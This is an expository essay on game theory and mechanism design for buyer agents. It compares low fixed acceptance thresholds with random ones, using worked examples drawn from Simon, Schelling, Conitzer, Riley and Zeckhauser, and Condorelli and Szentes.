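# Low Fixed or Random Acceptance Thresholds for Buyer Agents

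## The buyer agent, its threshold and the seller who prices against it

A buyer agent is software that decides whether to accept a seller's price on behalf of a person or firm, known in economics as the principal. The simplest buyer agent has an acceptance threshold, which means it buys at any price up to the threshold and refuses anything higher. Its weakness is that a seller who learns the threshold has no reason to ask for less. The principal can respond by binding the agent to a low threshold that stays the same for every offer, or by having it draw a new threshold at random each time.

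A low fixed threshold generally does better than a random one when sellers can see the rule, believe the agent will stick to it, and have costs the buyer can estimate reasonably well. The case for a random threshold is strongest when the buyer knows so little about costs that any single number could be badly wrong. If sellers cannot see the rule or do not believe it, neither threshold does much to lower the price of a one-off sale.

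### Good enough, and what it costs

The idea of settling for a good enough price owes its standard form to Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. His prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), described a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, searches until something meets it, and then stops. He called this satisficing. It is appealing because a satisficer needs only a standard and the patience to wait for something that meets it. Choosing the best alternative requires knowing every alternative and its consequences, and searching optimally also requires estimating what another day of searching would cost and bring in.

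*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) uses the example of a man selling a house. Each day he sets an acceptance price. If any offers exceed it, he takes the highest; otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new acceptance price the next morning. If he knew the probability distribution of each day's offers, he could calculate the best acceptance price by working backward from a final day on which he is certain to sell. Each day's best price equals what he expects to receive if he does not sell that day. If he doesn't know the distribution, he can start high, watch the offers, and adjust his price until he gets an offer he will take.

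In this example, the offers come from a distribution that stays the same whatever acceptance price the man picks, so his choice affects only which offers he takes. If instead a buyer holds the threshold and a seller who knows it names the price, the threshold also affects the price. Simon's rule of thumb for adjusting the threshold does even worse against such a seller. He reported that aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, which is sensible when the alternatives don't depend on the buyer's aspirations. But a buyer that lowers its standards after a run of high prices rewards an attentive seller for charging them.

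The same gap appears in recent work on AI. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed agents that aim to land inside an acceptable range of outcomes. They avoid maximization for safety, because an agent that pushes a badly specified objective as far as it can may do extreme or nonsensical things. One of their examples is the task of buying ten oranges or apples in total for at most one euro apiece. Their guarantees hold in an environment where fixed probabilities govern what follows each action. A fruit seller who knew about the cap would not fit that assumption, because he would set his price to match it. The agent would fulfill its aspiration exactly, and the principal would pay the most it allowed, one euro apiece.

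### The game, step by step

The situation to analyse has four steps.

1. The buyer fixes the agent's rule for accepting prices.
2. The seller learns all of the rule, some of it or none of it.
3. The seller names a single take-it-or-leave-it price, the ask.
4. The agent accepts or rejects, and the game is over.

Throughout, the item is worth 100 to the principal, who gains 40 if the agent buys at 60 and nothing if it rejects. The seller's cost is the lowest price at which it would rather sell than not. If that cost is 40, a sale creates a total gain of 60, and the price determines how the principal and the seller split it. Real haggling often takes several rounds of offers and counteroffers. Here the seller makes only one ask, so the buyer's bargaining power comes entirely from its acceptance rule, which makes the rule's effect much easier to see.

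### A buyer that cannot bind itself

A buyer agent that announces a threshold of 60 but remains free to change its mind will still accept an ask of 99, because accepting gains it 1 and rejecting gains it nothing. It will accept any ask below 100 for the same reason, and at exactly 100 it is indifferent. A seller who knows what the item is worth to the principal will therefore ask for 100, or a cent less to be safe, and keep the entire gain of 60.

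The same logic applies outside shopping. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, a paper on games in which one player can commit before the other moves, notes that stating an intention achieves nothing if the speaker would later want to abandon it, because the other player anticipates this. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" made any offer absolutely final. If both parties there know each other's limits, whoever makes the first final offer wins, and the other party can take it or leave it "as he chooses (and who chooses to take it)." The rules of the four-step game make the seller's ask final, so a buyer with no commitment of its own is in the same position as Schelling's second party and takes the offer.

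But the seller needs to know the value of 100. If it has to guess, it will sometimes guess low, and the buyer keeps the difference. Some tests of AI agents include this uncertainty. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the seller agent starts with only a probability that the buyer has high demand and must infer the actual demand from the buyer's behavior.

A buyer agent's behaviour can reveal how much a consumer would pay, even if the agent is never given a figure. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer agent shop for headphones on behalf of consumers whose willingness to pay ranged from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent received a verbal description of the consumer with no dollar figure, such as a consultant who flies a lot and wants something reliable. In the other half, it received a maximum budget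 and strict instructions to keep it confidential. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Each extra dollar of true willingness to pay raised the estimate by an average of one dollar with the verbal description, but only 21 cents with the confidential budget. Removing occupations, possessions and similar clues from the finished transcripts lowered the first figure only to 93 cents, so most of the information came from how the agent shopped.

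Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could learn but did not have sellers set prices with that information. Their result is still awkward for anyone relying on secrecy. An agent that will accept any price below its principal's value is protected only if the seller doesn't know that value, and a chatty, well-briefed shopping agent may reveal it while being helpful.

### Making a refusal believable

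A buyer can make a low threshold credible by committing to it, which means binding himself in advance to a rule, including the rejections he would later regret. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays any more than that. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, and he would lose money overall at every price above $16,000. He would therefore rather walk away than pay more, and knowing that the house is worth $20,000 to him no longer helps the seller get a higher price.

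A low fixed threshold works in this way. It depends on credibility, the seller's justified belief that the buyer will follow the rule even when tempted to break it. The principal's value does not have to be hidden. Schelling pointed out that credibility can easily fail. In his example, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the third party would have good reason to agree, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

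The seller also has to know about the commitment. Observability is how fully and accurately the seller learns the rule before naming a price. A binding rule that the seller can't see doesn't change the asking price and only makes the buyer miss some purchases. Schelling called such a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

He also saw how an agent could help here. A buyer's representative who has authority to pay at most $16,000, and whose board of directors cannot meet again for months, holds a strong position as long as the seller knows about both constraints. Software seems well suited to this role because a seller cannot persuade it to exceed a hard-coded limit, but the principal may be able to edit the code between offers, and the seller may not be able to see the code.

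Many instructions to agents are not commitments. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a test buyer's private brief for a used road bike listed at $800 sets a budget of $720 but adds that the buyer can stretch to $750. A seller who read that brief would ignore the $720 figure.

An agent committed to a threshold of 50 will turn away a seller whose cost is 55, even though a sale at any price between 55 and 100 would have left both sides better off. Schelling listed this among the general hazards of commitment, since one side can lock itself into a position that the other is unable to meet.

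### Knowing the rule and knowing the draw

So far the threshold has been fixed, with a single number applying to every offer. A random threshold is drawn afresh for each offer from a set distribution. The seller may know the distribution (the possible numbers and their odds) without knowing which number the agent has drawn. If the seller learns the number before naming a price, the arrangement is called a shown draw. Discussions of randomized buying often treat these two cases as one, although they lead to quite different behaviour.

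Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between thresholds of 50 and 70, and the seller's cost is 40. If the seller knows about the coin but hasn't seen how it landed, an ask of 50 always succeeds and earns 10, while an ask of 70 succeeds half the time and earns 30 when it does, for an average of 15. The seller therefore asks 70, half the sales fall through, and the principal gains 15 on average. If the seller sees the result of the same coin toss before asking, it asks for exactly the threshold, every sale goes through, and the principal gains 40 on average. These odds serve the principal poorly when the draw is hidden, but other odds would give different results.

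When the seller sees the drawn threshold, randomizing cannot earn the principal more than the best fixed threshold in the draw, whatever the odds. The seller responds to each number as though it were a fixed threshold, so the principal receives an average of what those thresholds would have earned separately, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Here a fixed threshold of 50 would have given the principal 50 every time. Conitzer makes the general point with a small game in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

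| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which pays her more whatever the follower does. The follower anticipates this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If she can commit to Down, he switches to Right and she gets 2. She can do better by committing to a lottery that puts slightly more than half the weight on Down. Right remains his best reply, and her average payoff approaches 2.5. She makes this gain only because he must move before the lottery is settled. If he sees which row has come up before he moves, she can average no more than the 2 she would get by committing to Down.

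So committing to a hidden lottery can beat every fixed commitment in some games, but not in the pricing game when the seller's cost is known.

### What the answer depends on

Four conditions determine whether a low fixed threshold or a random one suits the buyer better. The first is how much the buyer knows about the seller's cost. If the cost is certainly 40, a threshold slightly above 40 captures nearly all the gain from trade. If it could be anywhere from 0 to 100, every threshold risks either losing a sale or overpaying. A classic theorem still supports a single threshold when the buyer knows the odds of each cost. A buyer that does not know the odds may prefer to limit its regret, which is the gap between what it gained and what it would have gained had it known the cost. The other three conditions are whether sellers can see the threshold rule, whether the buyer can keep to it when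 a seller asks 60 and the threshold is 50, and whether sellers can inspect the agent's code instead of relying on its word. Game theorists model code inspection with games in which players submit programs that can read one another, and they call a stable outcome a program equilibrium.

Theory can establish which rule is best once these conditions are fixed, but it generally assumes that the seller calculates correctly. Laboratory experiments test that assumption with people. The experimenter assigns the values and costs, and so can calculate exactly how much potential gain each side missed, although the sums at stake are usually small. Auctions and online marketplaces involve large sums and experienced sellers. They also use the closest everyday equivalent of the acceptance threshold, the reserve price, which is a limit beyond which an auctioneer will not trade and may be public or secret.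 But researchers seldom observe the traders' true costs in these markets, and traders who keep a reserve secret may differ in other ways from those who publish it. With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same negotiation hundreds of times and change one line of the instructions, which is impossible in a real market, but the results are specific to the models and prompts tested, and a newer model may bargain differently.

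## Theory when the seller's cost is known and the rule is seen

The easiest case for a fixed threshold is when the buyer knows the seller's cost, the seller sees the acceptance rule, and both are sure the agent will follow it. Suppose again that the item is worth 100 to the principal, but the seller's cost is now 20, so a sale creates a total gain of 80. The figures in this example are simple arithmetic, not results from a published study.

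### The example in numbers

Against a fixed threshold of 25, the seller can ask for 25 and earn 5, or ask for more and earn nothing. It asks for 25, and the principal gains 75.

The agent can instead draw its threshold at random, with every number from 20 to 100 equally likely, and keep the draw hidden. It then accepts an ask of p with probability (100 − p)/80. The seller's average profit is its margin times that probability, (p − 20)(100 − p)/80, which is highest at p = 60. Half of the asks at that price fail. A successful one gives the principal a gain of 40, so its average gain is 20. The seller also averages 20, and the remaining 40 of the possible 80 is lost when sales fail.

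If the seller sees the draw before naming a price, it asks for exactly that number. Every sale goes through, at an average price of 60, and the principal gains 40, twice what it gains when the draw is hidden.

The buyer can do better by drawing the threshold from a lower range than 20 to 100. If the hidden threshold is drawn from between 20 and 30, the seller asks 25, just as it would against a fixed threshold of 25. But the agent still rejects that ask half the time, so the principal gains 37.5 on average instead of 75. Narrowing the range further doesn't solve this, because whenever the range starts at the seller's cost and all its numbers are equally likely, the seller's best ask is the midpoint and half the sales fail. The principal's average gain therefore stays below 40 however narrow the range becomes.

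The lowest thresholds cause the problem. If the agent draws between 25 and 30 instead, an ask of 25 always succeeds, and any higher ask loses the seller more in failed sales than it adds in margin. The seller therefore asks for 25 and the principal gains 75, so the randomness neither helps nor hurts.

| Rule | Ask | Chance of a sale | Principal's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
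| Fixed at 25 | 25 | 100% | 75 | 5 |
| Hidden draw, 20 to 100 | 60 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Shown draw, 20 to 100 | The draw, 60 on average | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Hidden draw, 20 to 30 | 25 | 50% | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| Shown draw, 20 to 30 | The draw, 25 on average | 100% | 75 | 5 |
| Hidden draw, 25 to 30 | 25 | 100% | 75 | 5 |

### Why no random rule does better

For any rule, fixed or random, let p be the ask the seller chooses and a the probability that the agent accepts it. On average, the principal gains a(100 − p) and the seller gains a(p − 20). The sum is 80a, which is at most 80. So if the seller's average profit is π, the principal's average gain is at most 80 − π.

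A fixed threshold of 20 + π leaves the seller with the same profit and never loses a sale, so it gives the principal 80 − π. So for any random rule that leaves the seller some profit, there is a fixed threshold that is at least as good for the principal, and strictly better if the random rule ever loses a sale. By lowering the fixed threshold towards 20, the buyer can bring its gain as close to 80 as it likes, and no rule can give it more than 80.

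The threshold should still be somewhat above the seller's cost. At exactly 20, the seller gains nothing from a sale and may not sell. At 20.01 it gains one cent, but if it ignores so small a gain, the principal loses a surplus of 79.99. With a threshold of 25, the principal gives up 5 so that the seller has a clear reason to sell.

### A random rule that leaves the seller indifferent

To hold the seller to an expected profit of 5, a random rule can accept an ask of p with probability at most 5/(p − 20). For example, an ask of 45 gives the seller a margin of 25, so if the agent accepted it more than a fifth of the time, the seller could earn more than 5 on average by asking for 45.

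An agent whose rule exactly meets this limit accepts any ask up to 25, accepts an ask of p between 25 and 100 with probability 5/(p − 20), and rejects anything above 100. Half of its thresholds fall between 25 and 30, and one in 16 is exactly 100. The average threshold is 25 + 5 ln 16, or about 38.9. No other rule that limits the seller's expected profit to 5 has thresholds as high as these.

The seller now gains 5 on average whatever price it asks between 25 and 100, so it has no reason to prefer one price to another. The principal's average gain is 75 at an ask of 25, but drops to 35 at 30, 15 at 40, 5 at 60 and zero at 100. The rule therefore matches the fixed threshold of 25 only if the seller asks for 25.

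Under this rule, hiding the draw can help the buyer. If the seller saw each threshold before asking, it would charge 38.9 on average and leave the principal with 61.1. If the draw is hidden and the seller makes the lowest ask, the principal gets 75. In the earlier cases, hiding the draw did worse than showing it because so many sales failed.

*Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2016) breaks the same tie in a closely related problem by moving a little probability from the highest value to the lowest. Here, suppose that one draw in every hundred moves from 100 down to 25. Every ask above 25 then succeeds one percentage point less often. An ask of 30 earns the seller 4.90 and an ask of 100 earns it 4.20, so 25 is now the best choice. But a seller that asks for 30 gives up only 10 cents on average, while the principal's gain falls from 75 to about 34. Against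 a fixed threshold of 25, a seller that asked for 30 would lose its entire profit.

The rule is also sensitive to small mistakes about cost. Suppose the seller's cost is 21. The seller still asks 25 against a fixed threshold of 25. Against the original random rule, the seller's best ask rises to 100, where the principal gains nothing. With the one-in-a-hundred adjustment, the best ask is about 42 and the principal gains about 12. This particular spread of thresholds works only if the buyer knows the cost almost exactly, so despite its wide range it is a poor hedge against not knowing the cost.

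### Why lotteries help in other games

In the small game from Conitzer, the leader earns more from a hidden lottery between Up and Down than from committing to Down. The follower will play Right only if she puts enough probability on Down. Once he plays Right, she gets 3 from Up and only 2 from Down, so any probability on Down beyond what he needs lowers her average payoff. With the lottery, she can put just enough probability on Down and play Up the rest of the time.

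A buyer has no comparable saving to make. The seller asks for 25 because it knows the agent would refuse 26, and the buyer loses nothing from a refusal that never has to happen. Refusing 26 only some of the time would weaken the seller's reason to ask for 25 without saving the buyer any money.

Lotteries also help a player whose opponent could exploit knowing its next move. Conitzer gives the example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where committing openly to Rock is a poor idea but committing to play each move a third of the time does no harm. Randomizing also helps security patrols, because an attacker who knows where the guards will be can go somewhere else. A buyer with a threshold of 25, by contrast, wants the seller to know its exact threshold, because an ask even a cent above it leaves both of them with nothing.

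Even when a lottery is the best commitment, it tends to be unstable, meaning that the follower has another reply that is just as good for him but worse for the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, studied games with finitely many actions and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They proved that, with probability one, such a game has a single best commitment, which is either a stable definite action or an unstable lottery.

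In Conitzer's game, the leader's best lottery is 50-50, which leaves the follower indifferent. She averages 2.5 if he plays Right and 0.5 if he plays Left. If she plays Down 51% of the time, Right becomes better for him, but only by 0.02, and a follower who is careless about that difference can still lower her payoff by 2. Bulinski and colleagues warn that a follower can seriously harm the leader by making a small sacrifice, perhaps by accident. Their theorem doesn't directly cover the pricing game, where prices vary continuously and every rejected ask earns the seller zero, but the rule that makes the seller indifferent has the same weakness.

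### When the buyer cannot refuse a good price

Randomness becomes much more valuable if the buyer can't commit to rejecting a profitable price. Since such a buyer accepts any asking price below its valuation, a random draw affects the price only if it changes the valuation.

Condorelli and Szentes analysed this problem. Their buyer chooses the probability distribution of her own valuation, which lies between 0 and 1. The seller, whose cost is zero, sees the distribution but not the valuation drawn from it, and names a price. The buyer purchases if her valuation is at least the price. In one of their examples, a person chooses an education whose effect on her productivity is uncertain. An employer sees her degree but not her productivity when making a wage offer.

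If the buyer made her valuation 1 for certain, the seller would charge 1 and she would gain nothing. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side invests and the other then captures the return. She does better by making her valuation uncertain, even though it will then often be lower.

If the seller's maximum profit is π, the chance of a sale at any price p is at most π/p. The distribution that reaches this limit at every price from π to 1 has the highest valuations consistent with that profit. It also makes a price of π as profitable as any other, and no lower price could earn π because the seller has only one item to sell. So for a given π, this distribution is best for the buyer, because it gives her both the highest valuations and the lowest price.

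Her average gain is the area under the curve π/p between π and 1, which equals π ln(1/π). A smaller π lowers the price but also tends to lower her valuation. She gains 0.23 at π = 0.1 and 0.25 at π = 0.7. Her gain peaks at π = 1/e, or about 0.37, where its slope, ln(1/π) − 1, is zero. The price, the seller's profit and the buyer's gain are then all 1/e.

Every sale goes through in this outcome, but the buyer and seller together gain only 2/e, about 0.74 out of a possible 1, because the buyer deliberately keeps her valuation below its maximum much of the time. The published version, *Information Design in the Hold-up Problem* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2020), also allows some distributions to cost the buyer more than others. Sales still always go through, and the chance of a sale is still inversely proportional to the price, provided that the cost either consistently rises or consistently falls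 as the distribution becomes more spread out.

The same derivation applies when the valuation can be at most 100 and the seller's cost is 20. As with the random threshold above, the best distribution has the form π/(p − 20), with π = 80/e. The price is about 49.4 and each side gains about 29.4. The 2016 paper prints a higher profit for the case with a production cost, but its own distribution implies these figures. A buyer with a certain valuation of 100 and a believable threshold just above 20 would gain almost 80. With randomness, a buyer who can't refuse a good price gains a little over a third of that instead of nothing.

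The buyer can do better still if rare, very high valuations are possible. Condorelli and Szentes also considered a buyer whose average valuation has a ceiling. If the seller's cost is zero, the average is 50 and the maximum is 100, their formula gives a price of about 18.7, which leaves the buyer 31.3. If the maximum rises to 10,000 and the average stays at 50, the price falls to about 5.9 and the buyer keeps 44.1. As the maximum rises further, the amount she keeps approaches the full 50. The seller could wait for a rare buyer with a very high valuation, but on average that earns no more than selling to everyone at the low price.

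These results depend on the seller seeing the distribution. If it can't, the price goes to the maximum and the buyer gains nothing. However, Krähmer (2024) found in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* that the buyer still gains something when the cost of choosing a distribution is strictly convex.

### Choosing what the agent learns

Few buyers can choose how much they value an item, but many can choose how carefully to investigate it before buying. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) took the distribution of true valuations as given and let the buyer choose what information to receive about her own valuation. The seller knows how she investigates the item but not what she finds. She buys if she estimates that the item is worth at least its price.

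In their worked example, true valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the seller's cost is zero. If the buyer learns her valuation exactly, the seller charges 0.5, half the sales fail and she gains 0.125 on average. If she learns nothing, her estimate is always 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and she gains nothing. The buyer does best with partial information that produces estimates between about 0.20 and 0.87, distributed so that the seller earns the same at any price in that range. The seller then charges 0.20, every sale goes through and the buyer gains 0.30.

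At that price she buys regardless of her information, even when the item turns out to be worth less than she paid. The information helps her only by lowering the price, since the seller has to account for the low estimates she might have formed. A buyer agent that researches products very thoroughly could therefore leave its principal worse off than one with vaguer information, if the seller knows how thorough the agent is.

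A buyer who could commit to refusing any price above a threshold would do better than either. With a threshold barely above zero, she would buy every time for almost nothing and gain nearly 0.5, the average value of the item. Partial ignorance gives her about three-fifths of that gain.

Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, explain the difference using an algorithm much closer to a buyer agent. The buyer doesn't know the product exists until the algorithm recommends it, and the algorithm sees the price before deciding whether to recommend. If the seller's cost is known, the best algorithm recommends the product only when the price equals that cost. At any other price the buyer never hears of the product, so the seller can sell only at cost and the buyer captures the entire gain from trade.

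This works without the human buyer promising to refuse anything, because she never learns of a tempting price and so cannot give in to it. In Roesler and Szentes's model, the seller names a price after the buyer has decided what she will learn, and she can always buy without a recommendation, so the seller keeps some profit. Ichihashi and Smolin add that their algorithm fails if the seller's cost is even slightly higher than expected, since no sale would then be worth making. A threshold set a little above cost, such as 25 in the running example, leaves some room for that error.

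### Committing to a budget

A buyer of many units can commit to how much it will spend in total. Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026) argue in *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* that this commitment protects consumers from sellers with market power. Mental accounting is the habit of dividing money into separate budgets, such as one for restaurants and one for clothes, and refusing to move money between them. Economists usually explain it as a form of self-control.

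In one of their examples, a buyer sets a budget of 6 and values each unit at 4. The seller has 2 units in stock and no production cost. At a price of 3 the buyer buys both units, and at 4 she buys one and a half. The seller collects 6 either way, so it can't gain by raising the price above 3. If she had committed to buying 2 units instead, the seller could have charged just under 4 each and collected nearly 8.

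Burgh and colleagues prove that, for demand that varies smoothly with price, a seller of this kind never gains from a markup if and only if the buyer's total spending doesn't rise with the price. Among the rules that meet this condition and keep spending within a given limit, a fixed budget buys the most at every price. They present the result as a counterpart to Condorelli and Szentes's earlier one, in which a higher price reduces the chance of a sale rather than the quantity sold.

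The budget has to be rigid. In another of their examples, the buyer divides 100 between two groups of goods that she values mainly in combination. One seller supplies all of the first group, with 50 units in stock and a maximum price of 9. If she revises her budgets as prices change, the seller charges 9 and collects 75. If she always spends 50 on each group, the seller collects 50 at any price from 1 to 9. Burgh and colleagues calculate her utility as 50 with the rigid budget and 12.5 with the flexible one.

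That comparison assumes that the seller charges the rigid buyer 1. Charging her 9 would also earn the seller 50, but by the same formula her utility would be 10, lower than with the flexible budget. A fixed budget gives the seller no reason to raise the price, but also no reason to keep it low. The indifference-making threshold has the same flaw.

A positive production cost makes the seller prefer the higher price. If each unit in the simpler example costs the seller 1, it earns 4 by selling two units at a price of 3, and 4.5 by selling one and a half at a price of 4, so it charges 4 and the buyer gains nothing. Burgh and colleagues acknowledge that their protection against markups holds only when production costs are small relative to the price, and suggest digital goods as an example. A buyer who knew the cost could restore the seller's indifference by making her purchases inversely proportional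 to its margin over cost.

None of this helps with a single item that the buyer can't divide. An agent with a budget of 25 for one item buys it only if the price is 25 or less, so its budget is a fixed threshold.

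## Theory when the seller's cost is unknown

A buyer with a threshold of 25 does well if the seller's cost is 20 but buys nothing if the cost is 26. A random threshold seems to spread the risk of guessing the cost wrongly. We again assume that sellers know the rule and believe it.

### A theorem about shopkeepers

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, asked whether a shopkeeper should haggle. Their shopkeeper has one item and sees customers one at a time. He doesn't know what each customer would pay, only its probability distribution, and his pricing method doesn't affect who comes in. He and his customers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gains. He can commit to any selling procedure, and he tells each customer what it is. For example, he might quote a price and then toss a coin to decide whether to lower it, or take bids and accept them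 with stated odds. He can't call back a customer who has left.

They proved that none of these procedures beats naming one price and turning away anyone who refuses it. Haggling can let the shopkeeper charge different people different amounts, because eager customers may pay a high first price to avoid losing the item while others hold out for a lower one. But the prospect of a lower price also gives eager customers a reason to refuse the high one, and the shopkeeper loses at least as much from these refusals as he gains from charging different prices.

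The theorem works the same way with the roles reversed. Suppose the item is still worth 100 to the principal, but the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. (The figures for this buyer are simple arithmetic, not published results.) The agent draws a hidden threshold of 42 with probability 60% or 60 with probability 40%. A seller whose cost is below 30 asks for 42 and always sells. A seller whose cost is between 30 and 60 does better by asking for 60 and selling 40% of the time. The random threshold seems to let the agent pay low-cost sellers less while still buying from some high-cost ones.

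The principal gains 22.2 on average from this rule. It would have gained 24.4 with a fixed threshold of 42, or 24 with a fixed threshold of 60. The agent can't cut the lower threshold to 41 and keep the same sellers, because those with costs near 30 would then hold out for 60. The price it pays low-cost sellers therefore depends on how often it pays the high price to others.

### The proof for a buyer

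Under any buyer rule, a seller with cost c has some probability q(c) of making a sale and some average profit U(c). This seller can copy the ask of a seller with a higher cost d. It would then sell just as often at the same price and save d − c on each sale, so U(c) is at least U(d) + (d − c)q(d). The seller with cost d can also copy the ask of the seller with cost c, so U(d) is at least U(c) − (d − c)q(c). Both can be true only if q(d) is no larger than q(c), so higher-cost sellers cannot sell more often than lower-cost ones under any rule.

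Letting d approach c in the same two inequalities shows that a seller's profit U falls at the rate q(c) as its cost c rises. A seller's profit is therefore the integral of q over all costs above its own, plus the profit of the highest-cost seller, which the buyer should keep at zero.

The principal gets the total gain from trade minus the seller's profit. Let v be the value of the item, G(c) the probability that the cost is c or less, and g(c) its density. The average gain from trade is ∫(v − c) q(c) g(c) dc. In the seller's average profit, each q(x) counts once for every seller cheaper than x, which gives ∫q(x) G(x) dx. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

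principal's average gain = ∫ [v − c − G(c)/g(c)] q(c) g(c) dc.

The term in brackets is the principal's net gain from buying a little more often from sellers with cost c. The principal gains v − c on each extra purchase, but must also pay more to every seller with a lower cost, who could otherwise pretend to have cost c. The term G(c)/g(c) is this added payment per extra purchase.

The remaining step is to choose q. Any q that never rises with cost is a weighted average of cutoff rules, under which the agent buys from every seller below some cost and from none above it. With the hidden draw of 42 or 60, for example, sellers below 30 always sell and those between 30 and 60 sell 40% of the time. The agent could produce the same pattern by showing sellers a threshold of 30 with probability 60% and a threshold of 60 with probability 40%. The principal would gain 21 from the first and 24 from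 the second, and the weighted average is again 22.2. Since an average can't exceed its largest component, the best single cutoff gives the principal at least as much as any rule, and the agent can implement it with a fixed threshold.

Riley and Zeckhauser proved this result differently. They went through the intervals on which the bracketed term is positive or negative and showed that the best q has only one step. Like the averaging argument, their proof allows the term to change sign any number of times, so the theorem doesn't require a well-behaved cost distribution.

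### How low is too low

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, G(c)/g(c) equals c and the bracketed term is 100 − 2c. This term is positive for costs below 50 and negative for costs above 50, so the best threshold is 50. Half of all sellers accept it, and the principal gains 50 from each of them, or an average of 25 across all sellers.

If the agent instead shows each seller a threshold drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100, the principal gains 16.7. If the agent hides the threshold, a seller with cost c asks for (100 + c)/2 and sells half as often. The principal's gain also halves, to 8.3.

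| Rule | Chance of a sale | Principal's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Fixed at 25 | 25% | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| Shown draw, 0 to 100 | 50% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Hidden draw, 0 to 100 | 25% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Fixed at 5 | 5% | 4.8 | 0.1 |

A fixed threshold of r yields a gain of r(100 − r)/100. This falls below 16.7 once r is under about 21.1, and below 8.3 once r is under about 9.2. So although the best fixed threshold beats every random one, a fixed threshold set too low can do worse than even a crude random one.

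Even a little uncertainty about the seller's cost changes which thresholds are too low. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 30, a buyer with a threshold of 25 misses half the purchases and gains 37.5 on average. With a threshold of 30, the buyer purchases every time and gains 70. The lower threshold saves 5 on each purchase but loses 70 or more each time a purchase is missed. When costs are spread evenly from 20 up to some maximum, the best threshold equals that maximum if it is 60 or less, and is 60 otherwise.

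### A queue of sellers

A buyer's best threshold is lower when more sellers remain to try. This mirrors the result for Riley and Zeckhauser's shopkeeper, who pays a cost to bring in each new customer and whose best price, other things being equal, is higher when more customers remain. If sellers' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and approaching each seller costs 1, the best threshold for an endless supply of sellers is 10. The agent approaches ten sellers on average before buying at 10, which leaves the principal an average of 80 after search costs. With only one seller, the same threshold would gain an average of only 9.

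The theorem also holds when the shopkeeper is unsure of the distribution. He can revise his beliefs after each refusal and quote the next customer a different price, but he still does best to quote each customer only one. Riley and Zeckhauser found that his price may even rise after refusals. A buyer agent's threshold can therefore change from one seller to the next without being random.

The result can fail if the agent can go back to an earlier seller. One of their examples, translated to a buyer with a value of 100, has two sellers, each with a cost of 0, 25 or 50, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. If the agent can't go back, its best plan is to offer the first seller 25 and then the second 50, for an average gain of 68.8. If it can, it should offer the first seller 12.5, then the second 25, and return to the first with 50 if both refuse, for an average gain of 73.4.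 A first seller with a cost of 0 is just willing to take 12.5, because waiting would get it 50 only if the second seller refuses, which happens a quarter of the time.

In this plan, the first seller's uncertainty about the second has the same effect as a random draw, although the agent does not randomize. The uncertainty is believable because the agent can actually go to another seller. The advantage disappears when the supply of sellers is endless and there is nothing to learn about costs.

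### A buyer with no odds

The theorem requires the buyer to assign a probability to each possible cost, but these probabilities needn't come from good data. A buyer unsure which of several cost distributions is right can weight each by how likely it seems, and the weighted average is itself a distribution with a best fixed threshold. Uncertainty about the distribution is therefore a reason to randomize only if the buyer also wants something other than the highest average gain.

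The buyer can instead limit its regret at not having known the seller's cost. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) applies this aim to a seller who knows only the range in which a customer's valuation lies. The seller minimizes its maximum regret by drawing a price at random from a range whose lowest price is well above zero. Customers with very low valuations never buy, but the seller couldn't have earned much from them.

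The customer sees the price before deciding, so the equivalent for a buyer agent is a random threshold that the seller sees before deciding. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the agent, which knows only that the seller's cost c lies between 0 and 100. If it knew c, it would set its threshold there and gain 100 − c, and its regret is how far it falls short of that gain. With a fixed threshold of r, the regret is r if the cost is 0, because the agent pays r for something it could have bought for almost nothing. If the cost is just above r, the agent misses a purchase that would have gained it 100 − r. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when r is 50, so the best fixed threshold has a worst-case regret of 50.

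A random threshold can even out the regret across costs. Let f(r) be the density of the draws, which run from 0 to some top value b. As the cost c rises, the gain with full knowledge falls by 1 per unit of cost, and the agent's average gain falls by (100 − c)f(c) per unit, because draws at c no longer lead to a purchase. The regret stays the same if these rates are equal, which requires f(c) = 1/(100 − c). The probabilities must add up to one, so ln(100/(100 − b)) = 1 and b = 100 − 100/e, or about 63.2.

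For any cost c up to 63.2, the principal's average gain is then 63.2 − c and its regret is 36.8. At higher costs the agent never buys, so the regret is the whole possible gain, which is less than 36.8.

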